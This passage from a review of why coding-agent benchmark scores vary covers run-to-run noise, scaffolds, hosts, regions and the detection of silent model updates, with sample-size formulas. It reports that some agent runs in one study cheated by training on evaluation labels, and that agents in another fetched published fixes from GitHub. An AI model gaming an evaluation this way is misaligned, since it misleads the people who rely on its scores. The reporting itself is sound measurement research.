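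Devstral-2, the only model the researchers did not host themselves, had standard deviations of 1.1 to 1.7 points, within the range of 0.7 to 1.8 for the two self-hosted models. If Mistral changed anything during the experiment, the change was too small to make Devstral-2's results visibly more erratic than the others.

These models are old and fairly weak by the standards of late 2026, and neither scaffold condenses the conversation. Commercial agents such as Codex do condense long conversations, which could add randomness. Bjarnason and colleagues left that question to later work, so a tester of a commercial agent can't assume that their figure of 1.5 points applies.

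### Solving a task once and solving it every time

An average of 34.4% could describe an agent that always solves the same third of the tasks. It could also describe one that has a 34.4% chance on every task. Comparing pass^k, which requires all k attempts to succeed, with the more lenient pass@k helps to tell these apart. The lenient measure is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each task has had m attempts, of which c succeeded, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate them as

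pass@k = the average over tasks of 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = the average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. Both formulas look at every possible choice of k attempts from the m on record. Take a task that the agent solved in 7 of 10 runs, and let k be 5. With only three failures, every choice of five runs includes a success, so the task contributes 100% to pass@5. Of the 252 possible choices, 21 consist entirely of successes, so it contributes 8.3% to pass^5. When k is 1, both measures reduce to the ordinary average, pass@1.

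For DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym, pass@1 was 34.4%, pass@5 was 52.9% and pass^5 was 15.5%. If the agent's chance of solving each task had been 34.4% on every run, pass@5 would have been about 88% and pass^5 only 0.5%. The agent must therefore have solved some tasks almost every time and many others hardly ever.

Subtracting pass^5 from pass@5 gives the share of tasks on which five attempts would produce both successes and failures. That share is about 37% for this agent. It is 27% for Devstral-2 on nano-agent, a much stronger combination, which had a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. Two testers should expect their results to differ on many individual tasks even if their overall scores agree, because gains on some tasks cancel losses on others. If an agent now fails a task that it solved in the spring, that alone is very weak evidence that the product has changed.

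### Fifty-two runs of each pairing

Benchmarks average over many tasks, but a company may care about only one job. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) measured how much results on a single task vary in *Identical Runs, Different Results*. They gave coding agents a working program that predicts whether a US airline flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and asked them to improve it. The score was the AUC, the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. The original program scored 0.7148 on a million flights that the agents never saw.

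In the main study, three open-source agents (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) each worked with two models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash). Each of the six pairings ran 52 times with the same data, instructions, computing budget and type of machine. The pairings' average scores ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095. The standard deviation between identical runs of a typical pairing was larger, at 0.0107.

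Almost all of this variation comes from differences in the quality of the programs the agents wrote from the same starting point, not from the scoring. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka retrained delivered programs from scratch, the AUC changed by at most about 0.0002 in the cases they checked.

They then calculated what would happen if a tester compared two agents on the same model using three runs of each. The agent with the lower average over all runs came out ahead in 28% to 44% of such comparisons, depending on the pair, where 50% would be no better than chance.

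Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules on data, either by training on the labelled file meant for evaluation or by computing features from the batch of flights they were asked to score. These runs included the seven highest scores in the study. The figures above exclude all ten. Including them raises the typical SD from 0.0107 to 0.0133, so some of the apparent random variation in an unaudited benchmark may come from occasional cheating.

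Another part of the study resembles a test for a silent update, except that the researchers knew about the change. They switched the three agents from GLM-5.3 Flash to the larger GLM-5.3 and ran each another 52 times. The average score rose by 0.0091, more than seven times its standard error, so the improvement was very unlikely to be due to chance. Yet a tester who ran each model only once would have seen the smaller model score higher 28% of the time, and could have mistaken a vendor's switch to the larger model for a decline.

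Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka pinned the version of every agent and requested the models by fixed names. They could not pin the models themselves, because the hosted service they used selected the build for each run and did not record which one it used. They acknowledge that the spread in their results includes the effect of any changes at the host during the runs. That effect is probably small, since the main study took only two days and, in the runs on GLM-5.3, the first and second halves had the same average to four decimal places. Comparing the halves would reveal a lasting change partway through, but not an intermittent fault that affected both equally.

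### A self-hosted model

Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, largely removed this doubt by running the model on their own hardware. They work for Explyt and tested the company's coding agent with the model GLM-5.1. The benchmark had 16 programming scenarios, each played once with a relaxed simulated user and once with an irritable one, for a total of 32 test points. They ran the whole set five times without changing anything.

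The overall index, on a scale from 0 to 100, had a mean of 67.28 and an SD of 0.94. Podivilov and colleagues take this as a sign that their small benchmark is stable. The individual results look much less stable. Formal checks, such as automated tests and comparisons of files, gave these results over the five runs:

| Runs passed, out of five | Test points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 |
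| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 |

Sixteen of the 32 points passed in some runs and failed in others, although no vendor could have altered the model. That share is higher than in either of the two SWE-bench Verified examples. Another language model played the users, so some of the variation may have come from the simulated users rather than the agent.

The index varies so little mainly because it averages the formal checks with five scores from an AI judge. If the 32 points pass or fail independently, the counts in the table imply that the pass rate alone has an SD of about six points. A buyer who looks only at the index could conclude that the agent behaves almost identically every time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a related problem in which a scoring program gives very different runs the same score, so close agreement between repeats is evidence of the scorer's stability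 and not the agent's.

A larger experiment on science tasks found similar instability. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find and operate specialised models from astronomy and genetics within a time limit. They varied the instructions, the time limit, the model and two other features, and ran every combination five times. In 42% of the combinations, the agent submitted an answer in some runs and ran out of time in others. Averaging only the finished runs would leave out these timeouts.

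### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a tester runs two agents n times each. If the SD between runs is σ, the average of n runs has a standard error of σ/√n, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of σ × √(2/n). By the usual convention, the tester calls the difference real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, a threshold that chance alone crosses 5% of the time. A true difference of exactly 1.96 standard errors would cross it only half the time, because the measured difference is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. To have an 80% chance of crossing the threshold, the true difference must be larger by another 0.84 standard errors. Solving for n gives the formula that Bjarnason and colleagues use:

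runs per arm = 2 × SD² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / difference²

An arm is one side of the comparison. With an SD of 1.5 points, the median in the experiment, detecting a two-point difference requires 2 × 2.25 × 7.84 / 4 = 8.8 runs per arm, rounded up to 9. A one-point difference requires 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. The other columns use the smallest and largest SDs from the experiment.

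| True difference | SD of 0.7 points | SD of 1.5 points | SD of 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

On SWE-bench Verified, 36 runs of each of two agents would take 36,000 attempts. The formula assumes that the tester knows the SD and that scores follow a bell curve, which is roughly true of 11 of the 12 settings. The entries of one, two or three runs are therefore too low for a tester who has to estimate the SD from those runs.

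The SD estimated from three runs can be far off, and published intervals do not always allow for this. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark built from companies' real work, ran its best configuration, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, three times. It reports an overall interval of ±1.83 points and concludes that its scores are stable and its rankings reproducible. But its 95% intervals for individual fields of work each extend exactly one SD either side of the mean. With three runs, a correct 95% interval extends about 2.5 SDs. If the overall interval was calculated the same way, the correct one is about ±4.5 points. The paper also repeated only one configuration, so the repeats cannot show that the rankings are reproducible.

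Comparing single runs is unreliable even with a significance test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2018 experiment by Reimers and Gurevych, who compared one score from each of two identical systems and found apparently significant differences in up to 26% of cases, against a nominal rate of 5%. One run of each system does not show how much results vary between runs, so the test cannot account for that variation.

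Studies recommend very different numbers of runs because they were trying to detect different things. Wiedmann and colleagues found that about five runs were enough to tell their configurations apart. Some of their agents had a full recipe for the task and others had to work everything out themselves, so many of the differences were large. Even so, among single runs in which the agent made a genuine attempt, real differences between configurations accounted for only 46% of the variance in scores. The rest was variation between repeated runs of the same configuration. Averaging five runs divides that variation by five, which raises the share due to real differences to about 81%.

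Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared competent agents on the same task, and the gaps between them were much smaller. By the same formula, confirming the benefit of the larger GLM model would take about 21 runs of each model. Separating the best and worst agents on one model would take between 39 and 113 runs of each agent, depending on the model. They chose these gaps after seeing the data, so the run counts are more an illustration of the problem's scale than a requirement.

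### Uncertainty from the choice of tasks

Repeating a benchmark does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. The tasks are a sample of the work people might give an agent, and a different sample would produce a different score.

The results for DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym allow a rough estimate of how much of a score's error comes from variation between runs and how much comes from the choice of tasks. If the 500 tasks were a random sample, a single run with a success rate of 34.4% would have a standard error of √(0.344 × 0.656 / 500), or about 2.1 points, from both sources combined. The SD between runs on the same tasks was 1.5 points, which leaves √(2.1² − 1.5²), or also about 1.5 points, for the choice of tasks. Averaging ten runs reduces the error from variation between runs to about 0.5 points but does not reduce the error from the choice of tasks.

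Which part of the uncertainty matters depends on the claim. A tester who wants to know whether a product has changed can use the same tasks both times. An unusually hard set then lowers both scores, so most of the uncertainty about tasks cancels out. That uncertainty remains for a buyer who wants to know how well the agent will do on their company's code, so 500 new tasks would be more useful to them than another run on the old ones.

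On small benchmarks, a single task can decide the outcome. In one example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, one configuration led another by 0.054 on a family of tasks, and a single task contributed an advantage of 0.300. Repeating the runs would show whether that advantage was luck, but not whether other tasks of the same kind would favour the same configuration.

Some recent benchmarks report the two kinds of variation separately. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), which covers engineering design, ran Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 three times on 26 tasks. It gives separate figures for variation between whole runs, variation within a task and differences between tasks, and warns that its intervals do not predict the score of a new run. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) runs each task five times and makes a similar split, after discarding runs that failed for technical reasons such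 as a dead test environment or exhausted credit. Discarding these runs makes sense for judging an agent's ability, but a tester of a live product should be more careful about what to discard, because customers also experience the vendor's own timeouts and failed requests.

The study of flight delays is an extreme case, with hundreds of runs on a single task. As the paper states, it measures variation on that task and does not show how the same agents would rank on others.

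### Comparing a new score with an old one

The sample-size formula assumes that the tester can run both arms as many times as needed. Someone checking a live product usually can't, because the earlier version is gone and its published score may come from a single run.

Suppose a tester published one run on a 500-task benchmark in March, and the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points. If a second tester runs it once in September, the two scores have to differ by more than about 4.2 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The second tester can lower this threshold by averaging many runs, but only to about 2.9 points, since nobody can repeat the run from March. If both testers had averaged nine runs each, the threshold would have been about 1.4 points.

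The word limits that Anthropic added to Claude Code's prompt in April 2026 lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. If the drop was three percentage points and the evaluation was as noisy as this example, a tester with one run before the change and one after would have had a 29% chance of detecting it. Four runs before and four after would have raised the chance to about 80%.

If a product's score changes no more than it does between identical runs, that is poor evidence that the product has not changed. It only limits how much any change could have affected the average score on that benchmark. The vendor might have switched to a cheaper model that does equally well on these tasks, or made the agent slower or less consistent without changing its average score.

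A larger difference is evidence that something other than luck differed between the two tests, but repeating the same setup will not show whether the cause was a silent update or different test conditions.

Noise measurements on a hosted product can include the effects of a temporary fault. In August 2025, a routing fault at Anthropic sent a small share of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Anyone repeating identical runs that month would have counted the bad answers as ordinary variation and set their noise floor too high. They would then have been less likely to notice the improvement after the fix.

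## Comparisons between scaffolds, hosts, languages and regions

Repeating identical runs shows how much a score varies by chance. To measure the effect of changing one part of an agent, researchers vary only that part. They usually choose the scaffold because anyone can replace it, whereas they can't change a vendor's routing and filters.

### One model in several scaffolds

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ran three models on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer. τ-bench comes with four scaffolds, which differ in how they prompt the model for its next action. Changing only the scaffold moved one model's score by as much as 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also changed the ranking of the models. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one scaffold and finished last under another.

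Each model attempted only 15 tasks once in each scaffold, so 0.267 is a difference of four tasks, and it is the largest of 18 such gaps. Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant differences and estimated that the noise in a single attempt was about as large as the spread. The result is a good reason to record which scaffold a tester used, but it doesn't reliably show how much the choice of scaffold matters.

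Zhang and colleagues got a much clearer result on their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, where an agent collects trade records from a deliberately unreliable service. In the original scaffold, ordinary code retries failed requests, pages through the results, removes duplicates and submits the records. On one task, seven models submitted the same records and got full marks for accuracy. When the researchers left those steps to the models, four still scored 1.000, but GPT-4o fell to 0.400, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B fell to zero. A tester using this task with the original scaffold would therefore see no change if a vendor replaced the strongest of these models with the weakest.

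Context management can also have a large effect. A coding agent's conversation grows with every file it reads and every test it runs, until it no longer fits in the context window. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compares two settings of a scaffold called Yuj. In the plain setting, Yuj sends the model the whole conversation, and the run stops when the window is full. In the managed setting, Yuj starts shortening old tool results once the prompt fills half the window. It also tells the model to try something else if the model keeps repeating a failing command. Lewis ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 480 seconds per attempt.

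| Context window (tokens) | Tasks solved, plain setting | Tasks solved, managed setting |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

Lewis ran each setting only once, but luck is very unlikely to explain the top row. The agent solved 34 tasks only with the managed setting and 5 only with the plain one, whereas chance would split such tasks about evenly. Three other models also solved more tasks at the smallest window, including Devstral, which went from 22 to 53.

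Fewer than 1% of tasks filled the largest window, and the advantage disappeared at that size. Commercial agents may be closer to this case. Codex still had a 272,000-token window after its reduction in July 2026. A test on ordinary SWE-bench tasks would probably have missed that reduction, although users with longer tasks could have noticed it.

Scaffolds often change an agent's token use more than its success rate. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, success rates differed between scaffolds by at most eight percentage points, and most of those differences were within the noise. Yet one scaffold, OpenCode, used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another, Goose.

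That ratio is probably too high. A scaffold normally sends its instructions and the conversation so far with every request, yet Goose's total averages only roughly 750 tokens per turn with one of the models. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that the instructions and tool definitions of mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal scaffold, alone take up about 800 tokens. Goose's count may therefore leave out repeated text that the other counts include. Vats and Golev name token accounting as a likely contributor to the gap.

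Other comparisons found smaller differences in cost. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compared scaffolds on 80 private coding tasks and found that a vendor-neutral scaffold cost 1.2 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as the alternatives. It found no clear difference in success rates, but its uncertainty intervals were 11 and 17 points wide, so it could have missed a fairly large difference. *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, from the Belgian research institute imec, reports that the combination of scaffold and model can double the cost of a solved task, from $0.35 to $0.70.

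### Why scaffold experiments disagree

Liu and Han tested whether changing the scaffold affects outcomes more than running the same agent again. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, a median of 13% of outcomes differed between two runs of the same setup. Swapping the scaffold also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%. No scaffold was consistently best across the models.

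Single runs could mislead even on a larger set of 445 tasks. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

Some pairings of model and scaffold did show large effects. On the larger set, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B. On the 45 hardest tasks, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. OpenCode's deficit with Qwen probably arose because Claude Code prompted the model to continue when a response hit the length limit, and OpenCode did not. Of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended this way, 33 failed. Raising the limit helped, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

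A scaffold therefore seems to matter most when it stops the model from working, as Lewis's smallest window did, and much less otherwise. A mismatch in format can be as damaging as a limit. *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (2026) tested Qwen3.8 Flash Next on 55 selected tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work, and changed only the commands the model used to operate the computer. The model's mean score fell from 81.64 to 28.90. In one task, it repeatedly wrote a coordinate as [780] when the new interface accepted only a plain number. Because the tasks were selected, the size of the drop may not be typical.

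Training can also make a model dependent on one scaffold. Liu and Han cite Thangarajah and colleagues, who found that models trained on one scaffold's transcripts lost up to 29 points in another. This might help explain why, on the 77 everyday digital tasks in *EverydayBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna passed 25 in OpenAI's own Codex but 17 in Goose, 16 in Pi and 10 in Qwen Code. But models do not always do better in their vendor's scaffold. On Liu and Han's hardest tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

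The gap in *EverydayBench* was also much smaller with GPT-6 Sol, which passed 30 tasks in Codex and 25 in Qwen Code. In Codex, it passed 30 tasks at high effort, 28 at the next higher setting and 35 at the maximum. The extra effort probably did not cause the drop from 30 to 28, so differences of a few tasks on this benchmark may well be due to chance.

Connecting a scaffold to a benchmark takes work, and a poor connection can make an agent look worse than it is. In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. Testers also struggle to keep other settings equal. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which compared 66 combinations of model and scaffold, requested high reasoning effort for all of them but warns that the same label may mean different amounts of thinking. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs and collects benchmarks,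 says some agent tools adjust the effort themselves in ways testers can't see or correct. *Finding the Right Fit* concludes that the best scaffold depends on the model and the task, but it ran each combination only once.

Researchers disagree about how much scaffolds matter. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, a position paper, argues that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the choice among comparably capable models. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Liu and Han found that the model had a larger effect than the scaffold, but their models ranged from small open ones to Opus 5.5. Switching models therefore often meant a large change in ability, so their result does not refute the position paper's narrower claim.

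A new scaffold release may thus change a product's cost without changing its success rate, unless it introduces a limit or a bug. Liu and Han ran Opus 5 in a year-old version of Claude Code, and it came within one task of its results in the newer version. This is only weak evidence that the versions perform equally well, because Liu and Han calculate that a test of 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference about half the time.

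### Time limits, hardware and web access

A score can also change when the agent does not. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with six allowances of computing resources. According to ZenML's summary of the experiment, *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), scores with the smallest and largest allowances differed by six percentage points. Up to about three times the specified resources, the extra capacity mainly prevented failures unrelated to the agent's work. Beyond that, it helped agents solve tasks they had previously failed. A tester who rents a larger machine for the second test could therefore record an improvement in an unchanged product.

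Benchmark maintainers also correct their tasks. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and released the fixes as version 2.1. The scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but their order hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958. Rankings within one version were therefore much more robust than comparisons of scores across versions. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since adjusted the time, processors and memory for each task in version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0. They also fixed some tasks and removed others that had become too easy, so scores on 3.0 and 4.0 are not directly comparable.

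Time limits make a score depend on speed. Vats and Golev stopped every attempt after 15 minutes, and OpenCode with the model MiniMax M2.5 failed 10 of its 50 tasks because it ran out of time. If a vendor's servers were busier on the day of a second test, more attempts would time out, even if the model's answers were just as good. But a longer limit does not always help. In one of Liu and Han's runs, nine OpenCode attempts hit a limit of 96 minutes. When they repeated the run with a ten-hour limit, no attempts timed out, but the number of solved tasks changed by only one.

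Internet access can affect scores much more, because many coding benchmarks use old problems whose solutions are public. In Liu and Han's early runs, 71% of attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the network. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, reran SWE-bench Multilingual after restricting access to the network and the project's history. Opus 4.6's score changed by less than one point, but Opus 4.8's score at maximum effort changed by 9.1 points and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 by 7.5. Two testers with different network rules could therefore disagree about how much better Opus 4.8 is than Opus 4.6.

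Tasks on live websites add changes that neither the tester nor the vendor controls. A shop can change its prices or rearrange its checkout page, making a task that was possible in March impossible in September. Scores can also rise without any improvement in the product. Epoch AI warns that agents with web search may find sites that repost parts of a benchmark, so testers have to keep a list of blocked sites up to date. These effects are hard to measure because a tester usually cannot restore earlier versions of the websites. Running a self-hosted agent with fixed weights and a fixed scaffold alongside the product partly addresses this problem. If both scores fall together, the websites are a more likely cause than the product.

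### One model name at several hosts

Many companies host the same open models. Epoch AI tested several of these models at different hosts on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and averaged four runs each time. Scores differed between hosts for every model. Hosts had more trouble with the recently released GLM-4.6 than with established models such as Qwen3.

Most of the problems Epoch AI describes arose in serving the models and had little to do with the weights. Some hosts refused requests because of heavy traffic, returned empty answers, or cut answers off before the advertised maximum length. In one case, OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts, failed to pass the reasoning-effort setting for gpt-oss-120b to Amazon Bedrock. The model then performed equally well at all three effort levels, so a tester could have concluded that effort makes no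 difference.

Scores from the same host also depend on how testers treat errors. In this experiment, Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and scored it as a wrong answer if it still failed, because it wanted to compare the hosts. For its regular benchmark results, it normally resolves such errors before publishing.

A host's limits are more likely to affect agents than simple question answering. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for testing AI systems in business use, describes office tasks that may require 13 images in one request, a choice among 25 tools and an answer longer than 32,768 tokens. Each host sets its own limits on images and answer length, and uses its own software to turn the model's text into tool calls. If a host allows only ten images, an agent will fail a task that needs 13, however capable the model is. *IBIB* found no documented case of a benchmark counting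 a host's limit as a model failure, but leaderboards do not keep the records needed to detect one.

The request format can affect scores even when the tester uses the developer's own service. According to MiniMax figures quoted by Epoch AI, the company's model scored 23 percentage points higher on τ-bench through MiniMax's format than through the one most hosts accept. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer format.

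Epoch AI also compared hosts on an agent benchmark, running GLM-4.6 on the retail tasks of τ-bench. GLM-4.6 played both the agent and the simulated customer, and the same host served both. The comparison shows whether changing the host affects the final score, but a faulty host could lower that score by making the simulated customer's replies worse rather than the agent's.

Outsiders sometimes cannot tell what kind of difference they have found. The LessWrong forum post *the name is not the model* compared two routes to one model alias through OpenRouter. About a tenth of the refusals on one route, and none on the other, cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that did not appear in the prompt. The model may have invented the rule, or a hidden layer may have added it. The comparison, with a sample of 100, shows that two routes can differ but not how common such differences are.

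### A review of 13 providers and four probes

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, combines a review of public documents with direct tests. It covers 13 providers, seven that develop models and six that host them, and examines whether each maintains a chain of custody for its safety evaluations. To do so, a provider would have to give a versioned name to what it evaluated, show users an identifier for the served version through the API, and explain which changes lead to a new evaluation or limit the claims of the old one. None of the 13 met the full standard in its public documents.

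The paper's four probes illustrate what testers can miss without such a chain. One tests for safety redirection without refusal, in which a system steers the user away from a request but never declines it. A tester who counts only refusals would overlook it, and two testers with different scoring rules could score identical answers differently.

In another probe, the behaviour of DeepSeek V3, an open model, varied with the endpoint serving it. This fits Epoch AI's results on other open models. Hidden instructions, filters, numerical precision and faulty software could each produce such a difference, and the paper concludes that outsiders cannot cleanly attribute it to any one of them.

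The language probe's results vary even within a single deployment. Models are trained on unequal amounts of text in each language, and a safety filter may work better in some languages than in others. Testers using German and English tasks can therefore get different scores when the vendor serves both the same system. If the testers also live in different countries, they might mistake a language effect for a regional one. Running both languages from both places would separate the two effects.

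The last probe repeated its tests over 30 days with deterministic settings, and behaviour also varied over time. This alone is weak evidence of an update, because batching can change a hosted model's output even at temperature 0. Some changes leave clearer signs. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) reports that on 19 September 2026 requests for `deepseek-v4-flash` began to reach a newer model without notice. The model name in the responses changed to `deepseek-flash`, and the old name disappeared from the list of available models. The researchers kept results from before and after the change separate. A tester who saved only the answers, without the model name in each response, could have averaged results from two different models.

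All four probes test how deployed models respond, mainly on safety, and do not measure whether agents complete tasks. An endpoint that words its answers differently might still solve the same share of coding problems. A small difference in how an endpoint formats tool calls could also ruin an agent's score without affecting a chat test.

### When two users get different variants

Two testers can also get different versions of a product because their subscription plans or regions differ. The same can happen during a staged rollout, when the vendor gives a new version to a growing share of users, or during an A/B test, when it gives two groups different versions to compare them.

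The table separates what vendors or reporters have documented from what could plausibly happen but would need a direct test.

| Source of difference | Documented | Plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Account tier | Claude Code at one time gave Pro subscribers Sonnet 5 by default and Max subscribers Opus 5 | Less reasoning on cheaper plans under the same model name |
| Region | Regional endpoints for Claude keep requests in one area, while global ones use spare capacity anywhere | Different success rates because of local hardware or filters |
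| Staged rollout | OpenAI's withdrawal of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o took about 24 hours | Two testers getting different agent scores during a long rollout |
| A/B test | OpenAI rolled back experiments with reasoning effort in Codex in July 2026 | Two testers with identical settings in different groups |

The documented cases show that the mechanisms exist, but most include no measurement of their effect on an agent's score. The difference between subscription plans is the strongest case, since it involves two different models. The evidence for region is weaker. The cloud company DigitalOcean confirms that routing logic can decide which region handles a request, but does not document a regional difference in quality. During Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025, the rate of misrouted requests varied widely between cloud platforms, but this does not show a difference between regions.

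Abraham and Bucknall found that testers usually cannot see which route a request took. If a vendor assigns a share p of accounts to a new version at random, the chance that two testers get different versions is 2p(1 − p). That is 18% when a tenth of accounts have the new version and 50% when half do.

Repeated runs can reveal that a vendor is serving several versions of a product, but only if the vendor assigns versions in certain ways. If it chooses a version for each run, a tester who makes many runs will see a mixture, and the scores will vary more than usual. If it assigns each account to one version, all the runs from that account will agree closely. A second tester whose account has a different version could get equally consistent but different scores, and both testers would wrongly conclude that they had measured the product precisely.

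There is little direct evidence on agents. Most of the scaffold experiments above used openly chosen models and scaffolds, run from a single setup. Epoch AI compared hosts, mostly with multiple-choice questions. None of these studies tested whether the same commercial agent's success rate differs between regions or between accounts on different plans.

### Paired controls

Before comparing two places, a tester needs to know how much results differ between two accounts in the same place. Liu and Han's reruns apply the same logic to scaffolds. The tester opens two accounts in one city with the same plan, app version, language and settings. Both attempt the same tasks at the same time, in fresh sessions. Any disagreement between their results measures the noise. A third, otherwise identical account then attempts the tasks in another city.

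Suppose the two accounts in Frankfurt disagree on 13 of 100 tasks, and one of them disagrees with an account in São Paulo on 15. The difference of two tasks is well within the range of chance, though without the second Frankfurt account, the 15 disagreements might have looked like a regional difference. If Frankfurt and São Paulo disagreed on 30 tasks, something other than ordinary noise would be a much more likely explanation. The tester should also compare overall success rates, since gains and losses on individual tasks can cancel out.

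Three accounts are too few to rule out an A/B test as the cause of a regional difference. If a vendor divides accounts evenly and at random between two groups, there is a one-in-four chance that both Frankfurt accounts fall into one group and the São Paulo account into the other. The control would then show little noise, and the tester would wrongly attribute the difference between experimental groups to region. With two accounts in each city, the chance of such a split falls to one in eight, and with four in each, it is less than 1%.

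As a further check, the tester can use each account from both cities. A difference that stays with the account points to its plan or experimental group, while one that follows the location points to the region. In web tasks, however, a difference that follows the location may also arise because a shop shows Brazilian visitors other prices and products, or because a slower connection pushes more attempts past the time limit. The tester can reduce these problems by keeping the agent's browser and files on a machine in one place and changing only the location from which requests reach the vendor. This works for a command-line agent, but not for one that runs entirely in the vendor's cloud.

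## Running the same benchmark on a live product over time

Testers can also keep their own setup fixed and repeat a benchmark on later dates. The best-known early example, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), predates today's agent products. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models then behind ChatGPT, on the same questions. The study shows how much results could change when a user's requests moved from one version to the next. It does not document a silent update, because OpenAI offered both versions of each model as named snapshots.

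Chen and colleagues set the temperature to 0.1 and left the system prompt at its default. The table covers four of their eight tasks and gives two different scores for the code task.

| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Count the "happy" numbers in a range | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
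| Answer a sensitive question directly | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Write code that passes tests as delivered | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| The same code with extra text removed | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |

GPT-4 became less willing to give opinions, answering 97.6% of survey questions in March and 22.1% in June. Many users already believed that GPT-4 was getting worse, and they took the study as proof. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, OpenAI conceded that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse".

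### Changed behaviour and lost ability

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that the study had found changes in behaviour but no evidence of lost capability. A capability is something a model can do given a suitable prompt, while behaviour is what it does given a particular prompt. Models acquire most capabilities in a long, expensive first stage of training. Vendors then adjust behaviour through fine-tuning, which is cheap enough to repeat often.

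The code task is the clearest example. Chen and colleagues sent GPT-4's answers to 50 easy programming problems straight to an automatic judge. By June, GPT-4 had begun to wrap its code in the formatting marks that chat apps use to display code neatly, and the judge rejected those marks as invalid Python. The first version of the study did not check whether the code inside was correct. The revised version did, and found that GPT-4 solved 35 problems in June, up from 26 in March. That gain could be luck, but there was no sign of a decline.

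For the prime-number task, the first version of the study used 500 numbers that were all prime, so a model that called every number prime would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4 had almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June. The March version listed the possible divisors but didn't try them. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task.

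The table shows the revised test, with 500 primes and 500 random composites. GPT-4's 51.1% in June fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, since calling nearly everything composite scores about 50%. But calling everything prime would also score 50%, so their account doesn't explain the 84.0% in March. The choice of composites probably does. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as checking the last digit. About 95% of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 have such a factor, and more than half are even. In March, GPT-4 may have recognised many of these easy composites and guessed "prime" for the rest.

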